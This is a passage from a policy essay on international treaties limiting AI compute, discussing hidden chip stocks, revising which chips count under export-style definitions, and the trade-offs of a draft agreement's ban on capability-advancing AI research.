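A falling ceiling also makes hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 H100e is less than 1 percent of a 12 million ceiling, but it would be two-thirds of the ceiling after four years. An incomplete first count therefore becomes a greater risk to each government as the ceiling falls. Two states that mainly want to preserve the ratio between them don't need to take this risk, because shared progress doesn't change the ratio.

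Scher and colleagues' draft agreement lets the parties change its training thresholds after it takes effect, rather than setting a schedule in advance. It requires only a few governments to agree to a change, so that they can act quickly. This avoids committing them to a forecast that may prove wrong, but a government that benefits from the existing thresholds could delay the change.

### Updating the definition of a chip

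Regular reviews of which chips count would cost much less. American export rules show why a treaty would need such reviews and why they tend to come late. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the original rules and could sell it to China until the US government changed them about a year after their introduction. Under a treaty with the same gap, those chips would have entered China unregistered, and inspectors would have had to find them afterward.

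The revised American criteria consider a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether the seller markets it for data centers. A seller can change the marketing without changing the chip. A treaty could cover every processor above a low performance level, but it would then cover gaming computers in private homes. Each review of the definition would also reopen negotiations over the ratio, because a new definition rarely increases both countries' stocks by the same percentage.

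### Restricting research

The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to keep a hardware limit effective by banning research that advances general AI capabilities or undermines verification. They say such bans are normally a bad idea but consider this one necessary for three reasons: steady progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, a sudden advance like the transformer could arrive without warning, and an entirely new approach to AI might need few chips. The draft exempts work on specific applications such as self-driving cars.

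Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs, which the treaty allows, use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so a government would struggle to recruit many of the best secretly.

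A research ban would restrict science broadly and lose whatever good the forbidden work would have done. Enforcement also looks much weaker than for chips. Researchers can move to a country outside the agreement, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centers may also keep them out of classified laboratories. Some useful research is also cheap. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR estimates that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to future work to determine how much a research ban would slow progress.

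A research ban could make the balance between rivals less stable. When researchers publish, both countries get the new methods, so the ratio of their chips remains a useful measure of their relative strength. If a ban ends open publication but fails to stop secret government work, only one side will have each new advance. Governments most worried about losing control of AI might accept that risk to slow progress, while those most worried about each other would have a reason to prefer open research and a limit on chips.

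*The Closing Window* points out that AI systems that can do the research themselves would make any ban much harder to enforce, because inspectors cannot keep track of them by interviewing a few thousand people. A limit on total compute would restrict how many of these systems each country could run at once, but every gain in efficiency would raise that number.
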